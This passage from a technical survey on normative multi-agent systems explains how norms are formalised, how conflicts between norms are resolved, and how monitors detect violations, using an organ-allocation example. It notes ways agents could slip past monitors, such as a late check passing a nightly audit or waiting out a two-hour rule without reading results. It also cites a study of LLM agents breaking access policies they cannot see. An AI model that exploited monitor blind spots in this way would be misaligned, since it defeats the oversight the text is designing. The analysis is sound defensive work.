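| Sanction | inform the board that `NOT done(check) AND done(assign)` |
| Repairs | stop the assignment; record the incident in a log; wait for an alarm that `check` is done; confirm it; resume the assignment |

A history is the ordered record of events up to a given moment. Three short histories are enough to test the violation condition:

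| History | Condition after the first event | Condition after the second event | Did the allocator break the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, then assign | false | false | no |
| assign only | true | (no second event) | yes |
| assign, then check | true | false | yes |

The condition gives the right verdict on the first two histories. In the third, it is true while the check is missing and becomes false again when the allocator does the check. The condition depends only on whether each of the two events has occurred, so it cannot distinguish the third history from the first.

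How much harm this does depends on when the system evaluates the condition. An enforcer that responds to each assignment as it happens will detect the missing check, because the check has not yet been run. A nightly audit will not, so an allocator could assign organs all day, run the compatibility checks at eleven in the evening, and pass. The repair plan also hides the violation, because it ends with the check that makes the condition false, and after a successful repair the only trace of the violation is the entry in the incident log.

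The version of this norm in dynamic logic, `[assign] done(check)`, avoids the problem because it concerns the state immediately after the assignment. Translating it to a plain formula about what has been done loses the order. The general rule that Aldewereld and colleagues give for conditional prohibitions, "C holds and the agent has sent the message", can lead to the same mistake, and it can also fail the other way round. Suppose an auction house forbids bids if the auction is closed. A buyer bids at ten and the auction closes at eleven. At five past eleven, the formula is true because the auction is closed and the buyer has sent a bid, even though the bid was legal. A designer can avoid both errors by comparing the time stamps on the platform's messages, but the published rule doesn't include this comparison.

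### A corrected condition

The repair is to evaluate the condition when the assignment occurs and to keep the result:

- When `assign(organ, recipient)` occurs, look for an earlier `ensure_compatibility(organ, recipient)` that has finished.
- If there is none, record `violated(organ, recipient)`. No later event removes this record.

As a formula over a history with time stamps, where o is the organ and r the recipient, the norm has been violated by the present moment if and only if

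`∃t₁ ≤ now: assign(o, r) at t₁ ∧ ¬∃t₀ < t₁: ensure_compatibility(o, r) finished at t₀`

In words, an assignment was made with no completed check before it. The formula is false for the first history and true for the other two. Once true, it stays true, because whether a check came before t₁ depends only on events before t₁, which later events can't change.

The variables o and r must stand for the same organ and recipient throughout. Otherwise an allocator could check a kidney against one patient and assign it to another, and the monitor would treat the check on the first patient as valid for the second.

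A monitor can evaluate the corrected condition once, at the assignment, and store only the verdict. This takes little storage, but the monitor must be running at every assignment. Alternatively, the monitor can keep the full time-stamped history and evaluate the condition whenever somebody needs the answer. This takes more storage and depends on accurate clocks, but it lets the institution re-examine old cases if it later finds that its definition of a compatibility check was wrong.

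### An alarm that comes before the violation

The record's second fault is a mismatch between the alarm and the violation condition. The alarm goes off when the assignment is *starting*, but the violation condition includes `done(assign)`, so it cannot be true at that point. The detection mechanism avoids this problem by testing only the other half of the condition, whether the check is missing.

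The plans then go ahead as if the violation had occurred. The enforcer informs the board that the allocator has assigned an organ without a check, and stops the assignment. If it stops the assignment in time, the message is false. After the repair, the check finishes before the assignment, as the norm requires. Even under the corrected condition, that sequence of completed actions is not a violation. The published record in effect sanctions the allocator for a violation that the enforcer has prevented.

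There are two consistent ways to write the record. To act on attempts, the institution should use a condition about the start of the assignment, `starting(assign) AND NOT done(check)`, and the board should learn of the attempt. To act on completed assignments, it should have the alarm go off when the assignment is done, and the repairs should withdraw the assignment. A later section discusses prevention and response, and which of the two versions suits organ allocation better.

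A smaller gap is that the repair plan may never finish. The enforcer waits for the allocator to complete the check while the organ deteriorates, and it has no instruction for what to do if the allocator never finishes it.

### Norms with a life cycle

A later design closes that gap by treating a violation as a stage with its own time limit. Alvarez-Napagao (2015), in *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures*, defines a norm as an addressee plus five elements. The activating condition starts the norm, and the deactivation condition makes it expire. While the norm is active, the maintenance condition must hold, and the norm is violated if it doesn't. The repair condition ends a violation, and the timeout limits how long the system waits for the repair.

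The thesis illustrates this with a traffic norm that becomes active when the driver is driving and expires when the driver stops. The maintenance condition is that the driver has not crossed a red light. The repair is a fine of 100, and the timeout is time 500. The norm has no operator such as `FORBIDDEN` because the conditions already determine what the driver must do or avoid.

The running example fits the same scheme:

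- The norm becomes active when an allocator considers an organ for a recipient.
- The maintenance condition is that the allocator has not assigned the organ to that recipient.
- The norm expires when the allocator has ensured that the two are compatible.
- The repair is a late compatibility check, and the timeout could be thirty minutes after the violation.

The monitor keeps each case in one of four states: active, violated, deactivated or failed. In the first history, the check moves the case from active to deactivated, and the later assignment does not violate the prohibition because it has expired. In the second, the assignment moves the case from active to violated, and the case moves to failed after thirty minutes without a check. In the third, the case is violated from the assignment until the late check repairs it. The order of events no longer causes trouble because the monitor evaluates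 each event according to the case's state when the event arrives.

One remaining weakness is that the monitor's rules move a repaired case to the same set of deactivated cases as one in which the allocator complied from the start, so by the end of the day the first and third histories again look alike. The logic behind the monitor is stricter, because in it a violation remains true for ever. An institution that wants to count breaches, or to punish repeat offenders more severely, should therefore also log every move into the violated state.

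These states belong to an instance of the norm, which is the norm applied to particular individuals. The compatibility norm is a single text, but an allocator that considers forty pairs of organ and recipient in a week creates forty instances, and one may fail while the other thirty-nine are in order. A monitor with a single flag for the whole norm could not record this. Alvarez-Napagao gives norms a separate life cycle, in which a norm is in force, in transition or deleted. A norm in transition creates no new instances, but the monitor keeps following existing ones to their end, so a violation from Monday must still be repaired if the regulation is repealed on Tuesday.

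Deadlines also need no special treatment, because they can be written as maintenance conditions. For the rule about hearts, the activating condition is the extraction, the maintenance condition is that fewer than six hours have passed, and the norm expires when the allocator assigns the heart. The norm therefore includes the reaction time, which had no place in the 2004 record. If the six hours run out before the heart is assigned, the maintenance condition fails and the instance is violated. The repair condition specifies what can still put it right, which answers García-Camino's question about missed deadlines.

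Alvarez-Napagao's first design allowed a repaired instance to become active again, which is natural for a driver who pays a fine and drives on. But he wanted planning software to be able to use the same norms, so he set out to express the life cycle in linear temporal logic, which describes what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. That logic cannot express a cycle that passes through more than one state, so in the final version a repair ends the instance. The system has to create a new instance to detect the next time the driver runs a red light.

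The scheme also merges the older record's sanctions and repairs into a single repair condition, so the fine "repairs" the crossing of the red light. That may be acceptable in traffic. In organ allocation, a fine does nothing for a patient with an incompatible kidney, so a designer would do better to keep the sanction and repair plans separate.

### Programs made of norms

Both designs so far describe norms as data that a monitor interprets. Another group of researchers made norms into a programming language. In Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, a program lists the agents, the initial facts and the effects of each action, followed by two kinds of rule. Counts-as rules derive violations from facts, and sanction rules derive new facts from violations. Their example is a train station:

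`at_platform, not ticket ⇒ viol1`

`viol1 ⇒ fined10`

The first rule marks a violation when a passenger is on the platform without a ticket, and the second imposes a fine of ten euros. After each action by an agent, the system updates the facts, applies the counts-as rules to find violations, and then applies the sanction rules. Enforcement is therefore an automatic part of running the program and doesn't depend on an enforcer agent.

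The program does not store violations. Dastani and colleagues compute them anew after every action. If the passenger buys a ticket while standing on the platform, `viol1` disappears, but `fined10` stays, because it has become one of the ordinary facts. The running example works in the same way with the rules

`assigned, not checked ⇒ viol`

`viol ⇒ reported_to_board`

The first rule is the same formula as the faulty violation condition in the organ record. Here it gives the right result even for the third history, because the system applies it immediately after the assignment and the report remains after the late check. However, the facts form a set, which cannot contain the same fact twice, so a second ten-euro fine for the same passenger would not be recorded unless the programmer added a date or a number to each fine.

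The language also has a special mark, `viol⊥`, for violations that must never occur. Before an action takes effect, the system computes the resulting state and refuses the action if that state would contain the mark. The literature calls this kind of prevention regimentation. It also resolves the mismatch between the alarm and the violation condition in the organ record, because the system can evaluate a condition about a *completed* assignment before the assignment happens.

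The correct verdict on the third history depends on applying the rules after every action. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) shows that this is one of several possible schedules, and that the same rules mean different things under different schedules.

Under the basic schedule, the system applies the counts-as rules and then the sanction rules once after each action. This can miss violations that a sanction itself causes. In one example, a driver crosses a red light and the system withdraws the fine from the driver's account. This takes the account below the bank's limit, which violates the bank's rules, but the system has already finished its round. A stricter schedule repeats both kinds of rule until nothing new follows. It catches the second violation, but the repetition may never end.

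A system can instead detect violations at once but let the marks accumulate and apply sanctions later, like a shop with a video camera. The loosest schedule also lets detection happen some time after the actions, like a shop without a camera. Aştefănoaei and colleagues observe that a customer in such a shop can take a product without paying and bring it back unnoticed. The same thing happens in the third history, where the allocator assigns an organ and completes the check before the system tries the counts-as rule, which by then no longer applies.

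For the looser schedules they also require fairness, meaning that a rule that remains applicable from some point on must eventually be applied. This catches an allocator that never runs the check. It does not help with the third history, because the rule is applicable only between the assignment and the late check. A designer who cannot test every action as it happens therefore needs a condition that refers to the order of events, such as the corrected one above.

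The early language handled obligations with deadlines poorly. Dastani and colleagues note that the state of a system can change by itself, as a clock does, but they give rules only for changes that agents cause. If no agent acts while the six hours for a heart run out, no rule fires. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) reports that later work on the language, by then called 2OPL, added constructs for obligations, permissions, prohibitions, deadlines and conditional norms, and for changing the norms themselves.

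## Settling exceptions and conflicts between norms

A system may go wrong even if its designer writes a correct record for every norm in a regulation, because one article often cancels part of what another requires. A set of norms is defeasible if adding a norm can cancel a duty that followed from the earlier ones. In classical logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues distinguish this from defeasibility of classification, in which a new rule changes what a term covers. For example, a Form 32 signed under threat does not count as consent. In both cases, a system needs a way to decide which of two applicable rules prevails.

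### Two articles about a police register

Their example comes from the Dutch regulations on registers of serious crime. Article 13.1 requires the system to log every automated procurement of data, unless a decree of the Minister of Justice exempts it. Article 13.5 lifts this duty if the data result from a linkage and somebody has drawn up a report of that linkage. Lightly tidied, with p for the procurement and k for the linkage, the two articles become

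`A13.1: OBLIGED(system DO record(p)) IF NOT(decree(p))`

`A13.5: NOT(OBLIGED(system DO record(p))) IF (from(p, k) AND reported(k))`

When data arrive from a reported linkage and no decree applies, the system derives both that it must log the procurement and that it need not. A human reader sees at once that Article 13.5 is the exception, but nothing in the two formulas marks it as one. The repair is to write the exception into the condition of the general rule:

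`OBLIGED(system DO record(p)) IF (NOT(decree(p)) AND NOT(from(p, k) AND reported(k)))`

| Exempt by decree? | From a linkage? | Linkage reported? | Article 13.1 | Article 13.5 | Merged norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | – | duty to log | does not apply | duty to log |
| no | yes | no | duty to log | does not apply | duty to log |
| no | yes | yes | duty to log | no duty | no duty |
| yes | no | – | does not apply | does not apply | no duty |
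| yes | yes | no | does not apply | does not apply | no duty |
| yes | yes | yes | does not apply | no duty | no duty |

The articles conflict only in the third row. "No duty" there means the system may still log the procurement. If the lawmakers meant to forbid this, the merged norm is incomplete and the designer has to add a prohibition.

Merging also leaves the timing unspecified, as in the organ record. If an officer reports the linkage only after the system has failed to log the procurement, an evening check will find no breach. The designer has to specify when the report must exist, and the obvious choice is the moment of procurement.

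### Merging by hand or linking the articles

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose two procedures, depending on how often the law changes. If it almost never changes, a designer merges the exceptions by hand, as above. The designer then has to find every clash, and the formulas no longer correspond one to one with the articles. If the law changes regularly, the designer keeps one entry per article, marks which entry is an exception to which, and lets a program generate the merged norm.

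They ask what a designer would have to change in the merged formula if a new article made an exception to the exception, but do not work it out. Take a hypothetical Article 13.7, under which Article 13.5 does not apply to data about minors. In the version merged by hand, the new condition belongs inside the second negation:

`... IF (NOT(decree(p)) AND NOT(from(p, k) AND reported(k) AND NOT(minor(p))))`

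The `minor(p)` condition is easy to misplace. A designer who appends `OR minor(p)` to the whole condition creates a duty to log data about minors even when the minister has exempted the procurement by decree, an exemption that Article 13.7 does not mention. This is manageable with two exceptions, but with thirty the designer has to work out which part of the formula came from which article before changing any of it.

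With explicit links, the three articles look like this:

`A13.1: OBLIGED(system DO record(p)) IF (NOT(decree(p)) AND NOT(EXCEPTION(A13.1)))`

`A13.5: EXCEPTION(A13.1) IF (from(p, k) AND reported(k) AND NOT(EXCEPTION(A13.5)))`

`A13.7: EXCEPTION(A13.5) IF minor(p)`

The program replaces each exception with its condition, starting from Article 13.7, and arrives at the same merged formula. In the published version, only Article 13.1 has a slot for exceptions, so the designer would have to add the last clause of Article 13.5 as well as the new entry. If every entry has such a slot from the start, the designer adds an exception by writing one entry and repeals it by deleting that entry. The links must not form a cycle, because the replacement would then never end.

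The generator was still work in progress in 2004, but the idea has lasted. Catala, a programming language for statutes, has default logic built in, and its users annotate the law article by article, according to OCaml's *package catala*. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) uses language models to translate institutional policies into a machine-readable graph, and records which rule overrides which as an annotation that later software could reason with. Linking looks like the better default for most public law, because software for taxes and social benefits can face legal changes every year and stay in use for decades (ECOOP, 2026).

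### The cost of defeasible reasoning

Both procedures settle all conflicts before the system runs. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues justified this by saying that defeasible logics had no efficient implementation, but at least one such logic already had one.

In defeasible logic, a program consists of facts, rules and a priority relation that settles which of two clashing rules wins. (There are also strict rules, which have no exceptions, and "defeaters", which can only block a conclusion.) Article 13 becomes

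`r1: automated ⇒ duty`

`r2: decree ⇒ ¬duty`

`r3: linkage, reported ⇒ ¬duty`

with r2 > r1 and r3 > r1. To derive a conclusion by such rules, the system needs a rule for it whose conditions hold, and every applicable rule for the opposite must lose to a stronger applicable rule on the conclusion's side. For data from a reported linkage, r3 beats r1, so there is no duty to log. Without the priority, neither conclusion would follow. Default logic, an older relative, can in that case yield two contradictory sets of conclusions, depending on which rule the system applies first. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes an explicit ordering of the rules as a way to avoid this.

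The case of the threatened donor fits the same scheme. Under one rule, a donor who signs form 32 has consented, but under a higher-priority rule, a donor who was threatened has not.

In *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001), Maher proved that a program can compute all the consequences of such a rule set in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The algorithm first rewrites the rules so that no priorities or defeaters remain. When it proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of the other rules, and when it establishes that a statement is unprovable, it deletes the rules that depend on it. A rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion. The algorithm deletes each symbol at most once, so the total work grows no faster than the rule set.

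*Efficient defeasible reasoning systems* (Maher, Rock and colleagues, 2000) also described two working implementations that could handle up to hundreds of thousands of rules. The 2004 statement is more accurate for default logic and similar systems, where the corresponding problem is intractable even for quite simple rule sets.

Maher's theorem covers only rules without variables, which limits its use for norms. A rule about "any procurement and any linkage" stands for a separate rule for each combination of the two, so the number of rules grows quickly. In *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning*, Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020) calculate that with 100,000 named things and three extra variables in a rule, showing that a single conclusion does not follow can require checking 10¹⁵ instances. They designed a variant of the logic that avoids this particular problem and ran it on up to a billion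 facts, but inference in the variant still takes exponential time in the worst case when rules contain variables. This is probably harmless for the police register, because the system decides about one procurement at a time and needs only the few rule instances that concern it.

The theorem also takes the priorities as given, so somebody still has to read Article 13 and decide that r3 takes priority over r1. Two rules conflict only if the conclusion of one is the exact negation of the other's. In this logic, a duty to send a kidney to Madrid and a duty to send the same kidney to Valencia do not conflict until a designer adds that it cannot go to both.

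Generating the merged norm in advance lets a lawyer review it before anyone depends on it. This is a better reason to do so than speed, which is no longer much of a reason to keep defeasible reasoning out of a running system. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), for example, encodes laws for robots in a version of defeasible logic with operators for duties and permissions.

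### Conflicts without an exception

Some conflicts between norms cannot be resolved by finding an exception. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, mention SWIFT, the international money-transfer system. American anti-terror law required SWIFT to disclose certain information about its customers, but European law, which also applied to it, prohibited this.

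One formal treatment collects the largest sets of norms that an agent can satisfy together. Suppose SWIFT must also log every request for data. There are then two such sets, disclosure with logging and secrecy with logging. A cautious system treats as binding only what every set requires, here logging. A bold system lists whatever at least one set requires, so it also reports the duties to disclose and to keep secret, which shows that they conflict. The cautious answer is convenient for software but somewhat misleading, since it makes disclosure look unregulated when two laws regulate it.

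A ranking of the norms would leave only one set, but nothing guarantees that a ranking exists. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite the case of someone with equal obligations to identical twins who can fulfil only one of them. A designer who meets such a conflict between two legal systems has no authority to rank them and should pass the question to someone who has. (Within a single policy the designer can fix an order, and a later section shows how one proved gate combines permits, requirements and prohibitions.)

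### Is there any way to comply?

Conflicts between two norms are easier to spot than conflicts among many. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, test the whole set of norms against the protocol. They call an institution norm consistent if the protocol allows at least one complete dialogue in which no agent sends a forbidden combination of messages and no obligation remains unfulfilled at the end.

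Suppose an organ exchange has three norms:

- Offer norm: if a hospital offers an organ, the allocator must later assign it.
- File norm: if the allocator assigns an organ, it must later send the recipient's medical file to the surgeon.
- Privacy norm: nobody may send a medical file.

The protocol allows three complete dialogues.

| Dialogue | Norm broken |
|---|---|
| offer, decline | offer norm |
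| offer, assign | file norm |
| offer, assign, send file | privacy norm |

No dialogue complies with all the norms, so the institution is inconsistent. Any two of these norms are compatible, so a designer who compared them only in pairs would miss the conflict. Without the privacy norm, for instance, the allocator can assign the organ and send the file. Adding an exception to the privacy norm for the surgeon who will operate makes the last dialogue compliant. Rules that language models extract from written policies can produce similar deadlocks, which a later section discusses.

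Esteva and colleagues can guarantee that the search returns an answer only if every variable ranges over a finite set, and even then the computation grows exponentially in the worst case.

An institution can also pass the test when nobody can lawfully allocate an organ in it. If the protocol lets a hospital enter the exchange and leave without offering anything, that dialogue triggers none of the norms, so the institution counts as consistent. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss stricter definitions, one of which requires the norms to be compatible in every situation that is a condition of some norm. Under that definition, the search would start from an offer and fail, as it should.

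### Norms that apply after a violation

Some norms come into force only when an agent has broken another. Pigozzi and van der Torre give an example in which there ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and there ought to be no sign if there is no dog. There is a dog. These statements are consistent, but a system that reasons from both the ideal situation (no dog, hence no sign) and the actual one will derive obligations both to have a sign and not to have one. Sanctions and repairs have the same structure, so almost every enforced norm has a norm of this kind attached to it.

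In *Norm Compliance Checking*, Jiang, Dignum and colleagues argue that checking interrelated norms one at a time gives wrong results. They join norms into a "norm net" with three connectives. AND means agents must comply with both norms, and OR means complying with one is enough. OE, for "or else", activates one norm only if an agent has violated the other.

*Organizational Compliance* (Jiang, 2015) gives the example of an exam in which students must hand in their answers within five minutes of the end, or else the teacher must disqualify them before marking.

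| What happens | Hand-in norm alone | Disqualification norm alone | Norm net |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time, teacher marks | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| late, teacher disqualifies, then marks | violated | satisfied | satisfied after a repair |
| late, teacher marks | violated | violated | violated |

In the first row, a separate check flags a violation by a teacher who has done nothing wrong. In the second, it reports a breach but does not register that the teacher has repaired it. Jiang gives that outcome its own state, "sub-ideal satisfied", which separates a repaired breach from a case with no breach, whereas the two looked the same in Alvarez-Napagao's monitor. The net is still satisfied when a teacher disqualifies a punctual student, and catching this abuse takes a further norm against disqualification without cause.

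To run the check, Jiang and colleagues translate the net into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur. Each norm has a place for compliance and one for violation, and a token in the hand-in norm's violation place activates the duty to disqualify. Software can then explore every reachable state. If every path violates the net, the norms are inconsistent.

The consistency test for the organ exchange also misses conflicts involving these "or else" norms, because it looks for one dialogue without violations and the norms become active only after a violation. Suppose the school also forbids teachers to disqualify anyone before marking. If the student hands in on time, everybody can comply, so the test succeeds. If the student is late, the teacher is both required and forbidden to disqualify the student before marking. To find such conflicts, a designer has to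 run a separate search from the late hand-in and from every other violation for which the norms prescribe a response.

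## Detecting violations with limited sight and time

Searching every possible dialogue before an institution opens can reveal conflicts between norms, but not whether a particular allocator later broke one. To detect a violation, a monitor needs a record of what happened and time to go through it, and it is often short of both. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore classify norms by two properties of the checks they require. A check is verifiable if a machine can carry it out from the institution's position, given enough time and resources. It is computational if a machine can do so at any moment, quickly and with few resources.

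### Five levels of verifiability

These properties lead to five levels. A designer can treat them as questions to ask in order, stopping at the first "yes":

1. Can the system check this at any moment from data it already has? Then it should do so whenever the need arises. For example, only a user with full control of a police register may appoint regular users, and any secure platform already stores access rights.
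2. Would an extra record or trigger make the check cheap? Then the designer should add one. Suppose a buyer must bid at least once before leaving an auction house. Searching the logs of every round at each exit would be slow, but a yes-or-no flag for each buyer gives the answer at once.
3. Can the system do the check, but only at too high a cost to do it all the time? Then it should wait for a quiet moment, run the check every night or every week, or inspect a random sample, as airports do with passengers. To find out whether an allocator passed over a better-matched patient, for instance, the system might have to rank the whole waiting list again for every organ.
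4. Does somebody else have the information to decide? Then the system should delegate the check. The administrator of a police register must correct incorrect data, but the software cannot detect a wrong address without another source.
5. Are there at least indirect signs? Two auctioneers may exchange a message that the platform cannot detect. The designer then has to look for something observable that tends to go with it, such as a strange run of prices.

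A police officer should not have more sensitive information than an investigation needs. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues use this norm to show that the hard part is determining when a violation occurs. A system can check an access log with little computation to see which files the officer opened, but only a supervisor who knows the case can judge whether the investigation needed them. If a colleague told the officer a suspect's medical history over lunch, no system records it. The levels therefore apply to individual checks, and a designer has to split a norm into those checks before classifying it.

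The compatibility norm comes apart in the same way. The log contains the assignment, and an index by organ and recipient makes it cheap to look for an earlier report of a compatibility check. Whether a laboratory test stands behind that report is a question for the laboratory. (A later section deals with reports that come from the very agent under scrutiny.)

Connecting a monitor to the right database can replace a question to a person with a simple lookup. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an office assistant to share a folder of onboarding documents with a colleague. One of the three files is a staffing plan that only managers and the personnel department may read, but nothing the assistant can read, including the file's name, reveals this. Wu and Gong ran five language models on 120 such cases, half of them harmless.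 A checker that examined only the content of each action judged 68.8% of the runs correctly, while one with access to the organisation's records on people, documents and permissions reached 93.0%. The gap is partly a result of the test's design, because Wu and Gong deliberately kept the decisive facts out of the visible text.

### A watch list, an alarm and a clock

An enforcer that compared every action of every agent with every norm would soon be overloaded. The remedy, which goes back to *Implementing Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2004), is for the platform to provide a "black list" of actions to watch and an alarm that goes off when a listed action is about to start, is running or has ended. The alarm is fast because it makes no further checks. The enforcer decides whether the action is legal.

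Deadlines need a separate service, because a deadline can pass without any agent doing anything. Checking every open deadline second by second would be expensive, so the platform has a clock that sends a signal when a deadline passes. For the rule that an allocator must assign a heart within six hours of its extraction, the services work together like this:

1. The enforcer puts the extraction and the assignment of hearts on the watch list.
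2. At 02:00 a surgeon finishes removing a heart, and the platform sends an alarm.
3. The enforcer works out that the rule now applies and sets the clock for 08:00.
4. If another alarm reports that the allocator has assigned this heart, the enforcer cancels the signal.
5. Otherwise the clock sends its signal at 08:00. The enforcer looks for an assignment in the history, finds none and records a violation.

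The alarm works only for actions in the institution's ontology, which also has to specify how to monitor each one, so a designer cannot simply set the alarm to detect "discriminate". When people act through a user interface, the alarm can be built into it. For example, police users enter a suspect's data through a special form, so the system can alert the enforcer when they submit it. This is reliable only if the form is the only way to enter the data, because an administrator who writes directly to the database will not set off the alarm.

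### Checking late or at random

Suppose the exchange has no clock service and audits its log at midnight instead. The surgeon removes the heart at 02:00, the allocator breaks the norm at 08:00 by failing to assign it, and the audit finds the breach 16 hours later. By then the heart is unusable, though the board can still reprimand the allocator. The same audit would be adequate for a police user who forgot to enter the source of some data, because the user can add it the next morning. The acceptable delay in detecting a violation therefore depends mainly on how long the violation can still be repaired.

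For the compatibility norm, a late audit also has to use the corrected violation condition, the one that refers to the order of events.

Random inspection has a different weakness. Suppose the enforcer inspects 5% of assignments, chosen at random, and allocators skip the compatibility check 20 times in a month. Each breach escapes with a probability of 0.95. If the inspections are independent, the chance of catching at least one breach is

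`1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64`

or about 64%. The institution will probably learn that it has a problem. But on average it catches only one breach in 20, and a patient who receives an unchecked kidney has a 5% chance that anybody notices. It would take 59 breaches to raise the chance of catching at least one to 95%.

The enforcer can also sample agents instead of actions at random. If it examines one allocator in 20 and all the breaches come from the same allocator, it has a 5% chance of finding any, but it will then find all 20 breaches. The average number caught is the same, so the choice depends on whether the institution would rather find a few breaches often or all of them rarely. Neither method protects individual patients, which is a good reason to reserve random checks for norms where a single breach does limited harm.

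### Histories that look the same

More computing time does not help a monitor that never received the fact needed to decide whether a norm was violated. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor by the set of histories that fit its observations. The monitor reports a violation if every history in the set violates the norm, reports compliance if none does, and gives no verdict if only some do.

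The three histories of the running example show how this works. Suppose a monitor records which events occurred but not their order.

| What happened | Histories that fit the observations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| check, then assign | check, then assign; assign, then check | undefined |
| assign only | assign only | violation |
| assign, then check | check, then assign; assign, then check | undefined |

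Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports is real, complete if it reports every real violation, and sufficient if it is both. The monitor in the table is sound but not complete. Any monitor of this kind is sound as long as the real history is always among its candidates, because it reports a violation only when every candidate is a violation. False alarms must therefore have another cause, such as a noisy camera ruling out the real history or a designer choosing to treat "undefined" as a violation.

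Two monitors that are insufficient alone can be sufficient together. Suppose the laboratory's system records when it finishes each compatibility check, and the organ exchange's system records when an allocator assigns each organ. Neither record alone can establish the order. If the laboratory's record shows ten o'clock and the exchange's shows nine, the allocator assigned the organ before the laboratory finished the check, provided the two clocks agree. In the paper's example, two cars meet at a narrow stretch of road where the car from the right has priority. Three simple monitors, each insufficient alone, together catch every violation. Determining whether a given combination is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

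Each extra monitor also costs money. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi treat choosing monitors as a budget problem, in which each possible monitor has a price and reveals part of the system's state. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a monitor that chooses, while the system runs, which of its observation resources to deploy.

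### Replacing the norm with one the monitor can check

If better observation is too expensive or impossible, a designer can change the norm instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a road with a 60 mph limit, where cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The speed camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. The closest norm it can check without falsely flagging anyone is a ban on driving at 80, so drivers at 70 are not caught.

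Their general method starts from a norm with a condition c, a content φ and a deadline d, and from a fixed list of yes-or-no questions that the monitor can answer about the current state. It replaces each part with a combination of those questions. Write φ⁻ for the widest combination that is true only where φ certainly holds, and φ⁺ for the narrowest one that is true wherever φ may hold. The replacements are then

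`obligation (c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)`

`prohibition (c, P(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)`

Here P stands for "prohibited". Each replacement settles doubts in the agent's favour. An obligation counts as fulfilled if the agent may have fulfilled it, and its deadline counts as past only when it certainly is. A prohibition covers only what is certainly forbidden, and it lapses as soon as its deadline may have come. Alechina and colleagues prove that any other norm the monitor could check without false alarms would miss at least as many violations. The method has to go through every combination of answers, about a million for 20 questions, and they show that the problem is so hard that a much faster general method is unlikely.

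They chose this direction so that no agent is penalized unfairly. A designer can instead settle doubts against the agent, which removes missed violations but introduces false alarms. This would be absurd for the speed camera, because it cannot tell 60 from 70 and the stricter norm would flag every car on the road.

The choice is less one-sided in organ allocation. Suppose the monitor cannot see the laboratory's results but records when the laboratory receives the blood samples for a compatibility test, which takes two to five hours. In a hypothetical month, allocators assign 100 kidneys, 11 of them before the test has finished.

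| Time from samples to assignment (invented) | Test finished | Test not finished |
|---|---|---|
| under 2 hours | 0 | 5 |
| 2 to 5 hours | 34 | 6 |
| over 5 hours | 55 | 0 |

The lenient norm forbids assigning a kidney within two hours of the samples' arrival. It flags five assignments, all of them real violations, and misses the other six violations. The strict norm forbids assigning within five hours. It flags 45 assignments, including all 11 violations and 34 assignments made by allocators who had waited for the result.

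If a flag leads to a fine, the lenient norm is fairer. If it leads to a telephone call before the operation, the strict norm is clearly better, since 34 unnecessary calls are a small price for stopping six more patients from receiving an untested kidney. The institution can also keep the "undefined" verdict, fine the five certain violators and have a coordinator ring the laboratory about the 40 assignments in between. (The next section takes up the choice of response.)

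Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norm is really in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. The drawback is that, under the lenient norm, an allocator that learns of the two-hour rule can send off the samples, wait two hours and assign the kidney without looking at the result.

### Inferring events that nobody recorded

Sometimes the designer cannot change the norm. Criado and Such (2015) point out in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that nobody can rewrite trading law to suit the monitor of an online marketplace. They instead reconstruct the missing actions from the recorded ones, much as authorities detect black-market deals through the money laundering that follows.

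In the main example, robots move between offices, and a robot may not enter an office that another one occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the start, one robot is in office A and another in office E. The robot in A leaves through a corridor with a camera. A moment later, a camera records the robot from E leaving A. No camera recorded it entering A, but each robot makes one move at a time, so it must have gone from E to A while the first robot was still there. A monitor that uses only the recorded moves finds no violation, while one that reasons backwards identifies the robot and the forbidden move.

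In Criado and Such's tests, reconstruction noticeably increased the number of violations detected. The method needs an accurate model of what the actions do and when they are possible. Such a model is easy to supply for robots in corridors and sometimes available for organ transplants. For example, if a surgeon's log shows a transplant, somebody must have assigned the kidney, even if the message is missing.

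### Who does the observing

*Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, shows how far designs differ in who observes, what the monitor has access to, and what it checks. For legal norms the observer is usually an institution or its officers, for social norms it is the other members of the group, and for moral norms it is the agent itself. A monitor can be part of the program it observes, with access to the program's internal state, or be external, with access only to outward behaviour. It can check states, such as a bank balance, or actions, such as a payment. Research on agents has mostly dealt with states, perhaps because actions are harder to recognise.

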